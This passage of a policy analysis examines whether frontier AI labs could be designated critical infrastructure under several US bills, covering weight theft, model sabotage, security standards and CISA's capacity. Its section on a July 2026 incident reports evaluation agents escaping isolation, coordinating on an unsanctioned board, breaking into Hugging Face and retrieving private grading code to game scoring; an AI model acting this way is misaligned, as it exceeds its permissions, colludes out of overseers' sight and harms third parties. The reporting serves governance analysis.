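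The framework would therefore cover theft of model weights, which financial supervision was never designed to prevent. But it does not specify what examiners could do if they found the safeguards inadequate. Its most detailed penalties are in a separate section on military and intelligence AI and apply to companies that conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs. It also places the burdens of the Solarium bargain on developers without the intelligence, priority help or liability shield that the bargain offers in return.

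In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, invoked the banking precedent when he proposed that independent assessors work inside AI companies and publish their findings. These private assessors could only investigate and report. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objected that they would lack the powers that make bank examiners effective. Federal examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close it, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report on CNBC's coverage.

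Hill is right about the difference in power, but assessors without a veto could still be useful. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, said in the same report that evaluators can force a company to make an informed decision before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that developers start hosting assessors now, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating concerns. Published findings would make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a serious weakness.

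Government policy is also moving toward outside scrutiny of AI labs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals from November include independent monitors at labs. On November 4, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use advanced AI, but the framework gives them no authority over the labs (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026).

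Who chooses the examiners matters as much as what they can see. Hill argued that assessors would resemble an internal compliance department if an AI company picked them, controlled their access and could disregard their conclusions. Federal examiners would avoid that problem, but not every weakness of the banking model. Hill acknowledged that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and have often been criticized for growing too close to the banks they oversee. The government could find that closeness even harder to avoid with frontier labs, because there are only a handful to examine and few people outside them understand the technology as well.

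## Whether a frontier AI lab meets the test for designation

Congress could place examiners inside AI labs through a law written only for labs. To do it through designation instead, the government would first have to show that a lab meets the test, which the Solarium Commission and the House bills word differently. The difference hardly matters for a pipeline or a bank, but for a lab it determines whether theft of the model weights counts, because a thief can copy the weights without interrupting the lab's service.

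### The wording of the three tests

Each text links something that happens to a company with a harm that follows. Katko's bill does this twice.

| Text | What happens to the company | What harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Solarium's later draft | "Impairment" of an entity | Consequences for national critical functions |
| Langevin's amendment | "Disruption" to a system, asset or facility the entity controls | Consequences for national critical functions |
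| Katko's bill, on harm to the nation | "Disruption to, or compromise of" an element of critical infrastructure | A debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| Katko's bill, on harm to other infrastructure | "Damage, disruption, or unauthorized access" to the element or its category | Disruption of a category of infrastructure and of the supply of a national critical function |

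The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's draft does not define "impairment". In ordinary English, something is impaired when it works less well than it did, which fits a shutdown or a faulty product better than a theft. But the draft also makes it the oversight council's purpose to prevent severe consequences from the "compromise" of designated infrastructure. Security engineers call a system compromised as soon as an intruder gets in, even if it keeps running.

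The government could argue that the drafters meant the same thing by both words. A lab could reply that the drafters deliberately chose the narrower word for designation. Careless wording seems the likelier explanation, given how unfinished the draft is.

The U.S. House text of Langevin's amendment has the narrowest wording, but "disruption" was only one of four factors the secretary had to consider when writing the criteria. The others were the company's role in critical supply chains or functions, its capacity to work with CISA, and "any other factors" the secretary found appropriate. The last factor allowed the secretary to consider theft but did not require it.

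Only Katko's bill, in the U.S. House text of October 2021, mentions "unauthorized access", which plainly covers copying a file without permission. But that access would have to disrupt a whole category of infrastructure and also impede a national critical function. A theft could more easily meet the bill's other test, under which the "compromise" of a system counts if its effect on national security alone would be debilitating. These tests too were factors for CISA's director to consider when writing the criteria, rather than fixed thresholds.

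Copying a frontier lab's model may do most of the damage by itself, because the thief can then run the model without the lab's restrictions on misuse. By contrast, an intruder who copies a pipeline company's network diagrams does little harm until someone uses them to stop the fuel.

### Whether a lab is already critical infrastructure

All three texts apply only to infrastructure that is already critical. The Solarium draft sets up procedures for designating "critical infrastructure", Katko's bill covers "an element of critical infrastructure", and Langevin's amendment covers "a critical infrastructure entity". A lab would therefore first have to meet the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, which concerns only the "incapacity or destruction" of systems and assets.

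Copying a model does not incapacitate or destroy it, so a lab would fail at this stage if theft were the only danger, even under the broader wording of Katko's bill. The government would have to show that the country could not do without the lab's service or its computing facilities. It could then also count the danger of theft when deciding whether the lab belonged in the tier.

Officials rarely apply the 2001 definition to individual companies. They treat companies as part of a sector, which for a lab would probably be information technology. Hayden, the former homeland security official, told Johnson that the new ANCHOR-CI framework lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a commentary by a former CISA official, says the framework also allows separate councils for issues that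 do not fit neatly into one sector.

CISA could therefore bring Anthropic or OpenAI into the information technology sector without the president or Congress. A seat on a council would help the government's case but would not prove that anything the lab owns meets the 2001 definition. A lab opposed to designation could raise that point in court under either the Solarium draft or Langevin's amendment.

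A lab would probably have a weak defense in arguing that it is not critical infrastructure, because the definition is so broad. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argues that almost anything can count as critical infrastructure under current policy, and that the framework is therefore unfit for regulating AI. Mercatus has a good point about the framework's breadth, but a definition that excludes so little is unlikely to exclude the labs. Designation would therefore depend mostly on the separate test for systemic importance.

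The question is easier for labs inside larger companies. Google runs a major cloud service and SpaceX runs a satellite network, so the government could designate either company without deciding anything about its AI models. Under the Solarium draft, the security standards would then protect the designated infrastructure but might not cover the model weights unless the secretary designated those too. Anthropic and OpenAI are harder cases because they are known mainly for their models.

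### CISA's view that AI rests on infrastructure

CISA's leadership does not currently regard AI models as critical infrastructure. Andersen, the acting director, told a conference on airport security that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", according to GovCIO Media. He gave communications networks and data centers as examples, and described AI itself as something "generated and derived from" what critical infrastructure provides.

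The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) takes a position between Andersen's and that of people who want to protect the models. It warns that as AI systems take over complex work, disrupting them could endanger vital national functions. But it focuses on protecting AI data centers, and its goal is "continuity of compute", meaning that they keep running through attacks and accidents.

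Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and counts the models, their weights and the software for training and testing them as infrastructure. Many services now run on models from a few companies, which trained them on much of the same data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this an "algorithmic monoculture", because systems built on the same model can fail in the same way at the same time. Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management center, told Johnson he expects the government eventually to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data center operators.

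The government treats pipelines, power plants and hospitals all as critical infrastructure, even though many power plants burn gas that pipelines deliver and hospitals depend on those plants. Andersen's argument about what AI is derived from therefore does not settle much. The 2001 definition also includes virtual systems, so a model is not excluded merely because it consists of files.

His position makes more sense as a way to set priorities. One data center may run models from several labs, so protecting it could keep more services going than helping any single lab. Data centers are also targets. In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and state media called them part of "the enemy's technological infrastructure".

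But guarding data centers helps mainly with outages. A thief with a stolen password can take the weights without entering the building, and securing the building does not fix a corrupted model. Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that, for these dangers, someone has to protect the model itself. That is separate from whether a model is important enough to be critical infrastructure, which depends on what would happen to its users without it.

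Katko's bill has the wording that best covers theft, but it would leave designations to the director of CISA, so Andersen's doubt that AI is infrastructure would matter most under that bill.

### How much infrastructure depends on a few models

There is plenty of evidence that infrastructure operators use AI, but much less that they depend on a particular lab. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and that utilities have long used machine learning to analyze data from sensors, meters and power plants. These are often single-purpose systems that predate today's frontier models, so an outage at OpenAI would not necessarily affect them.

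The same report cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees used AI applications at least several times a week. But an official who uses a chatbot every day to draft letters could probably manage without it for a week. In an MIT study from July 2025, 60 percent of organizations had evaluated business versions of generative AI tools, but only 5 percent had put one into regular use.

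These figures are old for such a fast-changing technology, and more recent accounts suggest deeper dependence. In December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues compared infrastructure's growing reliance on AI to utilities' move to connect their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which exposed them to cyberattacks they still struggle with. The authors also expect AI to replace some workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails.

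Government policy is likely to increase this dependence. Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, reported in September that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted to use AI to defend critical infrastructure. Cairncross also urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents they use there. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, so an operator whose agent fails may lose work that nobody else is doing.

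The clearest sign of dependence on one lab comes from the military. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the armed forces have used AI on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran. It cites a *Washington Post* article that called Anthropic's Claude "central" to the campaign. Commanders may find it hard to replace a model during an operation, especially if few others are approved for classified networks. The public evidence does not show how long they could manage without it.

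Official assessments do not reliably show how much hospitals or water utilities depend on a given lab, so until better ones exist, any claim about this is partly guesswork. The sector risk management agencies had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors, but GAO found gaps in the guidance they received, including on how to identify risks and judge their severity. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to fix the guidance.

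### How easily operators could switch

How fast an operator could change suppliers depends on what it uses the model for. A programmer can open a competitor's chatbot in minutes. A company that has built a lab's model into its own software would have to rewrite its instructions to the model and test the results. A hospital might have to repeat its safety review before a different model could summarize patient records.

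Some operators can prepare for an outage at an AI lab by using a large cloud service that sells models from several labs, or by keeping a freely downloadable model on their own computers as a backup. But if a major lab failed for a week, many customers would turn at once to the same few competitors, which might not have enough computing power for everyone.

This kind of backup failed on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all had problems at the same time. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that people working with AI coding agents could not switch because the obvious alternatives were also down. Anthropic's status page recorded almost three hours from the start of its investigation to the end of the incident.

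The times given in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a report in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for only about an hour. Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. It also listed Google's Gemini among the affected services, while dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) named only the other three.

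That is reasonable evidence that the country can cope without the leading chatbots for a few hours, but weak evidence that it could cope for a week. Most people can postpone three hours of work. An operator that uses AI to detect network intruders can cover an afternoon's outage with extra staff, but those people can't work extra shifts indefinitely.

The cause of the outages also matters for designation. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence or the result of a failure at a shared supplier. Such a supplier would be a better candidate for designation than any one lab, because its failure could take down all of them.

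### Verdicts on four cases

A lab could cause national harm in at least four ways, and the three texts treat them differently. The conclusions below are based on public information as of December 2026 and assume that the lab already meets the 2001 definition.

| Case | Solarium: "impairment" | Langevin: "disruption" | Katko: "disruption", "compromise" or "unauthorized access" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week-long outage | Covered, but probably not harmful enough for one of 120 places | Covered, with a fair chance at one of 200 places | Covered, but debilitating harm is hard to show |
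| Copied weights | Doubtful | Not covered, unless the secretary adds theft | Covered, if the stolen model is dangerous enough |
| A corrupted model in hospitals and utilities | Covered | Doubtful | Covered |
| The lab's own agents attacking others | Arguable for a large attack, but not for the July break-in | Not covered, unless the secretary adds it | Arguable for a large attack, but not for the July break-in |

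### A week-long outage

A week-long outage at a lab would count as both impairment and disruption, so the dispute would be about the size of the harm. CISA's list of national critical functions includes providing information technology products and services, so the government could point to the software companies and government offices that had lost a tool they use every day. It would not have to prove that a power plant or a hospital had stopped operating.

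Under the Solarium draft, though, a lab would compete with every other company in the country for 120 places. Losing Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud for a week would probably do more damage than losing any one lab for a week, because so many other services run on those clouds, including some of the labs' own. A lab would also have to outrank the payment networks, pipelines and telephone companies. If judged only on the damage an outage would cause, a lab would probably not qualify in 2026.

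A frontier lab would have a better chance of designation under Langevin's amendment, which allows up to 200 designations and makes a company's role in critical supply chains a separate factor. A lab whose model supports military operations could do well on that factor even if most of its other customers could switch to another provider.

Katko's bill doesn't limit how many entities can be designated, but the director would have to consider how likely an outage is to be debilitating. The events of September 3 give no sign that one would be. A longer outage might have been much worse, but the government would need evidence of which operators depended on the lab and how long they could manage without it.

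### Copied weights

A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of a lab's strongest model without the lab's customers noticing. The lab could still train and sell its models, but it would have lost control over who uses the copied one.

The harm depends on what the model can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Anthropic reported an early version of its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws in software. A government with its own copy could look for flaws in the systems that run American power plants, and no lab would be monitoring it for misuse. The danger would shrink as other developers caught up, but a lead of several months could give that government enough time to prepare an attack.

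Under the Solarium draft, the government would have to argue that a lab's loss of exclusive control over its most valuable asset "impairs" the lab. It could add that protecting sensitive information is on CISA's list of national critical functions. This second argument is rather strained, since one theft does not stop the rest of the country from protecting its secrets. A court might accept it, but Congress should not rely on a court doing so if it wants theft to count toward designation.

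Langevin's "disruption" does not cover the theft of a model, because copying a file leaves the original intact. The amendment also covers only systems under the company's control, and the stolen copy would run on someone else's computers. The secretary could have made theft one of the "other factors", but a lab could then reasonably have objected that this factor had little to do with the rest of the test.

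Katko's wording best fits the theft of a lab's model weights. The thief would gain unauthorized access to the lab's systems and compromise them, and a debilitating effect on national security would be enough to meet the test. The case would be weaker under the bill's other test, because the theft would not disrupt any infrastructure until someone used the model in an attack.

Even Katko's wording may not cover every case of "distillation", in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. A competitor that does this through ordinary paid accounts has broken the lab's rules, but may not have gained unauthorized access to anything.

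### A corrupted model in hospitals and utilities

Suppose an intruder secretly alters a model that hospitals use to check drug doses and water utilities use to adjust chemical treatment. The altered model works normally until certain situations arise, and then it gives wrong answers.

Such an attack could be hard to detect. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so an operator may not recognize a wrong one as a sign of tampering. People also check less carefully when an automated system offers an answer, according to a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

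Something similar almost happened in July 2025, although the attacker altered the software around the model rather than the model itself. The attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, and Amazon distributed them through its official channel. The affected extension had 964,000 installations, but a mistake in the attacker's code kept it from running.

The Solarium draft handles this case well. A model that gives dangerous answers is impaired, and the draft's definition of a national critical function includes the "corruption" or "dysfunction" of that function. CISA's list of these functions includes providing medical care and supplying water.

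Langevin's amendment uses the same definition of a national critical function, which lists "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" separately. Courts usually assume that lawmakers who use different words mean different things, so "disruption" by itself may not cover a model that keeps answering but answers wrongly. The government would probably have a better case for designation if it relied on the lab's role in delivering critical functions.

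The altered model would count as damaged and compromised under Katko's bill, and it could disrupt hospitals or water utilities as a category. National Security Memorandum 22, the policy behind the 2024 list, also covers this case because it includes the word "malfunction", but it does not cover theft.

This is the strongest of the four cases for designating a lab if many hospitals and utilities let the model affect treatment without careful checks. If only a few do, the harm to their patients and customers may be severe but not national in scale. The supplier reports in the Solarium draft and Langevin's amendment could help the government find out how many do.

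### A lab's own agents attacking others

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

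The break-in fits the tests badly because the three texts are mostly about what happens to the country when a company is the victim of an attack or accident. OpenAI's service did not stop, nobody stole its models, and the damage was to another company.

The government's best argument would be to compare a lab to a dam, which is critical partly because its failure would flood the towns below it. The isolation that should have kept the agents inside the evaluation is likewise a system, and it failed. California took a similar view when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the safeguards were inadequate and that the attack was a foreseeable result, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

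The comparison could hold under the Solarium draft, because "impairment" can describe a safeguard that no longer works. It could also hold under Katko's bill if "compromise" includes an internal failure. According to OpenAI, on July 19 five agents ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code, which closely resembles unauthorized access. "Disruption" is a poorer fit for agents that are actively working, although the secretary could have added a suitable factor under Langevin's amendment.

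The harm would still have to be national. No public evidence shows that the Hugging Face break-in impeded any national critical function, so it would not justify designation under any of the three texts. If hundreds of agents had instead shut down a regional power grid, the government could make a serious case for designation under the Solarium draft or Katko's bill.

Based on what happened in July, the wording fits Hugging Face better than OpenAI. Intruders entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and developers around the world download models from it. If someone had used that access to tamper with popular models, the damage could have spread to many companies that had never dealt with OpenAI.

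## What the proposed duties and support would change at a frontier AI lab

Suppose the secretary of homeland security designated a frontier lab under the later Solarium draft, despite the doubts about the test, and listed its model weights among the designated assets. For the first time, the lab would have to meet a security standard it had not written itself. State laws already require the largest developers to publish and follow safety and security plans, but each developer decides how demanding its plan is. How much the lab's security improved would depend mainly on whether the government wrote rules for protecting model weights and on who checked that the lab followed them.

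### How rules for model weights could come about

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's draft requires the common standards for the tier to suit every designated company, so they could not include rules specific to AI labs. The oversight council could require every company to restrict access to its most sensitive systems, but it could not limit how fast data may leave the computers that hold a model, because most designated companies have no model to protect.

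The clause on sector supplements, which lets the secretary add requirements for a single sector, offers a way around this. For a lab in the information technology sector, the process would have three steps:

1. The secretary proposes rules on model weights for the sector.
2. The sector risk management agency agrees. For information technology, that is the Department of Homeland Security, which the secretary runs.
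3. The federal agency that regulates the sector's security agrees. Information technology has no such agency.

A lab that disliked the rules could argue that the secretary may not skip the third step, so a sector without a security regulator can never have a supplement. The government would reply that it doesn't need a regulator's agreement in a sector that has no such regulator. The government's reading seems better, since the least regulated sectors are the ones most likely to need extra rules. Congress could settle the point by legislating a single sentence.

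A supplement also covers a whole sector, so it could bind designated makers of software and network equipment along with the labs. The secretary could avoid this by limiting the rules to companies that hold frontier models. California and New York already define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a federal rule could use the same threshold.

Once in force, the supplement would count as part of the tier's standards. The lab would have to certify every year that it met the rules on weights, and it would lose its liability shield if it did not. The rules could also address theft directly, because the draft takes its definition of "cybersecurity risk" from the Homeland Security Act, and that definition includes unauthorized access to information. The standards could therefore aim to prevent the copying of a model, even though a copied model may not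 count as harm when the secretary decides whether to designate a lab.

It is less certain that the standards could cover the lab's employees, because the draft authorizes only cybersecurity standards. A rule on who may enter a server room probably fits, because someone in the room could copy files from the machines. A rule requiring the lab to investigate its researchers' finances or foreign contacts would be easier to challenge.

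### What it takes to stop a foreign state

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, sets out a widely used scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a lab should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers a lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
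| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The early steps are fairly conventional. A lab keeps its weights on a few closely monitored systems, lets fewer people access them and hires outside experts to try to break in. The fifth level requires much more, including isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights. The RAND report predicts that this will take years and require help from national security agencies.

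Another measure at the top level is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines. Copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days, which would give the lab time to notice the transfer. The limit would hardly affect customers if it suited their traffic, because a written answer is a tiny file.

A common standard that suits utilities and banks would probably be close to RAND's second level, with parts of the third, though a supplement could set stricter requirements. The draft requires the council to build on existing industry practice as far as possible, but does not repeat this instruction for supplements. This matters at the fifth level, where there is little industry practice to copy.

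In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections for a new model after it could not rule out that the model might help someone develop biological weapons. The company designed these protections to stop criminals and other attackers without a state's resources, so they are closer to RAND's third security level than its fourth. Google also strengthened its security when a Gemini model approached a danger threshold for cyberattacks. Both labs have since trained much stronger models, so these statements are a poor guide to their security in late 2026.

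Claims like these are also hard to compare. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer to different technical standards in their published frameworks. The labs also differ in when they consider extra security necessary and which measures they then plan to take. A federal supplement would at least give them one standard to meet.

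Labs have a strong commercial reason to keep rivals from copying their models. They have less reason to pay for the fourth or fifth security level, because if a foreign state stole the weights, much of the harm would fall on other people. This is the underinvestment problem the Solarium Commission described, and probably the best argument for a binding rule on weights.

### Whether a yearly certificate is enough

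The same RAND study examined how the United States gets companies to follow security rules. The researchers compared seven programs covering chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified information and sensitive defense data. They also drew on an eighth, which approves cloud services for federal agencies. From January to March 2025, they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

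The study's researchers spoke to few current employees of AI labs, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. The researchers could not determine which program worked best because there was too little public data on how secure the companies had become. They had better evidence about compliance than about whether the rules prevented attacks.

The Solarium draft would have each company certify its own compliance, and two of the programs have relied on similar self-assessment. In the early years of the federal rules on health records, the government relied mainly on organizations' assessments of themselves. When it audited a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own security, until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity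 in addition to a password. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment.

Many of those organizations were small and had little security expertise, unlike a frontier lab. But a lab racing its competitors has its own reasons to assess itself leniently. Mitch and colleagues cite former AI lab employees who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow down.

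The draft lets the secretary assess a company but does not require it. The tier has only 120 companies, so the government could assess each one every year by doing ten a month. Congress could require annual assessments by law, and the RAND evidence suggests that it should.

Inspections also require enough inspectors and up-to-date standards. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and data breaches rose. CISA ran the chemical program until 2023, and an independent review found that officials had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years. A ten-year-old rule on model weights would be useless because it would predate today's models.

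Lawsuits would provide another check. A lab could use the liability shield only if it had actually met the standards, so a victim could challenge a false certificate in court, though not until after the theft had happened.

RAND's strictest proposal for AI would give the government more control than the Solarium draft. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect high-risk developers in person, try to break into their systems and collect risk reports every quarter. It could suspend the operations of a developer that did not comply. In the researchers' own judgment, this approach rates highest for security and likely compliance but also places the heaviest burden on industry. A certificate signed by the lab seems unlikely to give the same assurance.

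### What labs already have to do

A designated lab would already have some duties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The law's main requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The framework must cover how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering, including by its own staff. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use but not download.

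California sets no minimum level of security, so a developer complies as long as it follows its own plan, even a modest one. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The reporting rule is weak on theft. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but unauthorized copying of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, or in harm covered by another part of the definition. If a foreign agency copied a lab's best model, the lab would not have to report the theft unless it led to such harm.

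New York's RAISE Act has the same gap. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which brought the act closer to California's law, uses the same wording on stolen weights but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027. According to Pozza, Scott and White, it also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to issue regulations, so New York could add detail without passing another law.

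Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it followed its own framework. The developer may remove sensitive passages before sending the report to the state, and the law gives officials no explicit right to see the full version. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audits measure companies against their own standards.

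Illinois therefore has an outside auditor but no outside standard. The Solarium draft would supply an outside standard, but it does not require an audit, and the Illinois auditor would not have to check compliance with the federal rules. A lab subject to both would still be under more pressure than under either alone.

The federal government's arrangement for frontier models is voluntary. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* describes the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order calls for classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory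 licensing system. It mostly addresses what a model can do, and it sets no general standard for how a lab protects its weights.

| Subject | What labs already face | What the tier would change |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | A plan the lab writes, publishes and must follow | A binding federal standard, if the secretary writes a supplement |
| Proof of compliance | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | A yearly certificate, and possible federal assessments |
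| Theft that injures nobody | No specific state duty to report it in California or New York | The lab must report it to keep its liability shield |
| Responding to incidents | The published plan must cover it | Largely a repeat, plus plans for continuing operations |
| Suppliers | Not a required subject of the published plan | Reports on critical suppliers and software |
| Dangerous abilities and loss of control | Risk assessments and public summaries | Nothing |

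The tier would leave out much of what worries the states. A lab could meet every Solarium standard and still release a model that helps people make weapons, because the draft covers attacks on the company, not how customers use its products. The draft has no clause overriding state law on these subjects, so the state duties would continue.

Some paperwork would overlap. The Solarium draft would require the council to use public reports wherever possible, including the labs' frameworks and the published versions of the Illinois audits. Incident reports are harder to combine. California and New York can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of their own, but the draft has no general duty to report incidents. CISA's unfinished rule under the 2022 reporting law might qualify if it covered labs and the states accepted it as a response to catastrophic risk.

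People who study these laws disagree about whether government should set security standards for labs. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set standards and hold companies to them.

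The case for standards is stronger for model weights. Restricting access and monitoring large data transfers remain useful even as models improve. Transparency also works less well here than elsewhere, because a lab that published its defenses in detail would help attackers. California and New York let developers leave out such details for this reason, so the public can't tell a strong security plan from a weak one.

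### Threat intelligence and clearances

The draft requires the director of national intelligence to warn a lab promptly of threats, which is probably the most useful help it offers. A lab may know more than the government about how attackers use AI, because it can study the requests people send to its models, but it knows much less about who is planning to steal from it. If American intelligence learned that a foreign service had recruited a contractor at one of the lab's data centers, the lab might find no trace of this in its own records until the contractor acted.

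The draft makes less use of the lab's knowledge, because asking companies for information every two years is far too slow for AI. The June order also created a voluntary clearinghouse, led by the Treasury Department, where AI companies and infrastructure operators can find and fix software flaws together. The clearinghouse seems a better way for the lab to share its technical knowledge, and the lab can use it without being in the tier.

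A warning about a recruited contractor would almost certainly be classified. If nobody at the lab had a security clearance, officials might be able to share only a vague version. The draft does not mention clearances, although Katko's bill and the 2013 executive order both offered faster ones. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving labs more access to the government's staff-vetting programs and to its teams that test defenses by trying to break in. The government could offer both without designating any lab.

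### Help after an incident

If the lab accepted the Department of Homeland Security's help after a break-in, officials might recognize the intruder's methods from other cases and could ask agencies with powers abroad to act. The lab's own engineers would still understand its training systems better than any federal responder.

Even effective federal help could not undo the theft of a model. Once the thief has a copy, the lab can only fix the security flaw, work out what the thief took and prepare for misuse. Federal help would be more useful after sabotage, because investigators might find the altered model before hospitals or utilities had relied on it for long.

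The country has only a handful of frontier labs, so the others might guess which one was attacked within an hour of receiving the department's anonymous warning. The department also has 14 days to send that warning, which is a long time if the same attackers have already breached a second lab.

### The liability shield

A lab's most expensive lawsuits might come from people who were never its customers. If criminals stole a model and used it to shut down a chain of hospitals, the hospitals could sue the lab for guarding the weights badly. They would struggle to prove which model the criminals had used, and the lab would blame the criminals, but a single successful case could be very expensive. The shield would usually protect a lab that met its conditions from such a case.

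The shield would not cover a lawsuit over dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, since no cyber incident caused the harm. It also probably would not stop a state from fining a lab for breaking a transparency law, because the draft bars claims for "damages or harm", whereas such a fine punishes a failure to comply.

The shield might also protect a lab whose own AI is the attacker, because the draft does not define "cyber incident" or require the incident to happen on the designated company's systems. If OpenAI had been in the tier in July 2026 and met the conditions, it could have argued that the shield protected it from a lawsuit by Hugging Face. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and Congress could prevent it by limiting the shield to incidents in which the designated company is attacked.

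### Whether CISA could deliver

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress cut it by around $300 million. The proposed budget for 2027 is about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025. Acting director Nick Andersen said hundreds of new employees would join soon. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told McKay that the hiring would not last if the administration kept cutting.

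In late August 2026, CISA ended six kinds of free assessment that its regional staff had offered to infrastructure operators. The assessments helped companies examine their suppliers, security controls and ability to respond to incidents and ransomware (Healey, 2026, *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*). CISA said it was removing redundant services, but Tatyana Bolton, who leads an industry coalition for the security of industrial equipment, blamed "severe budget cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*).

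A frontier lab would lose little without these assessments, because it can pay for better ones. A water utility with a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time, would lose much more. But CISA would need the same assessment skills to run the tier, because its staff would have to read the lab's supplier reports, judge its security measures and help it after an attack.

AI is also adding to the agency's work. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* that CISA stopped publishing its weekly summaries of software flaws in September, as AI tools produced many new reports. The agency said it wanted to help companies decide which flaws to fix first. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves the agency little capacity to develop expertise in protecting model weights.

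The draft offers two partial remedies. The secretary could borrow experts from other agencies for an assessment if those agencies' heads agreed. The National Security Agency would be an obvious choice because it has a role in testing frontier models. CISA could also bring in outside specialists as fellows for up to two years. Many people with the right experience work at the labs, so CISA would have to keep fellows from inspecting their former employers.

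CISA could probably inspect a few labs properly with borrowed staff, but supporting another hundred or so companies at the same time would be much harder. If the agency fell behind, the public would lose more than a lab would, because a court could apply the liability shield even if no federal inspector had ever visited the lab.

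## A tier of designated firms or a new AI sector

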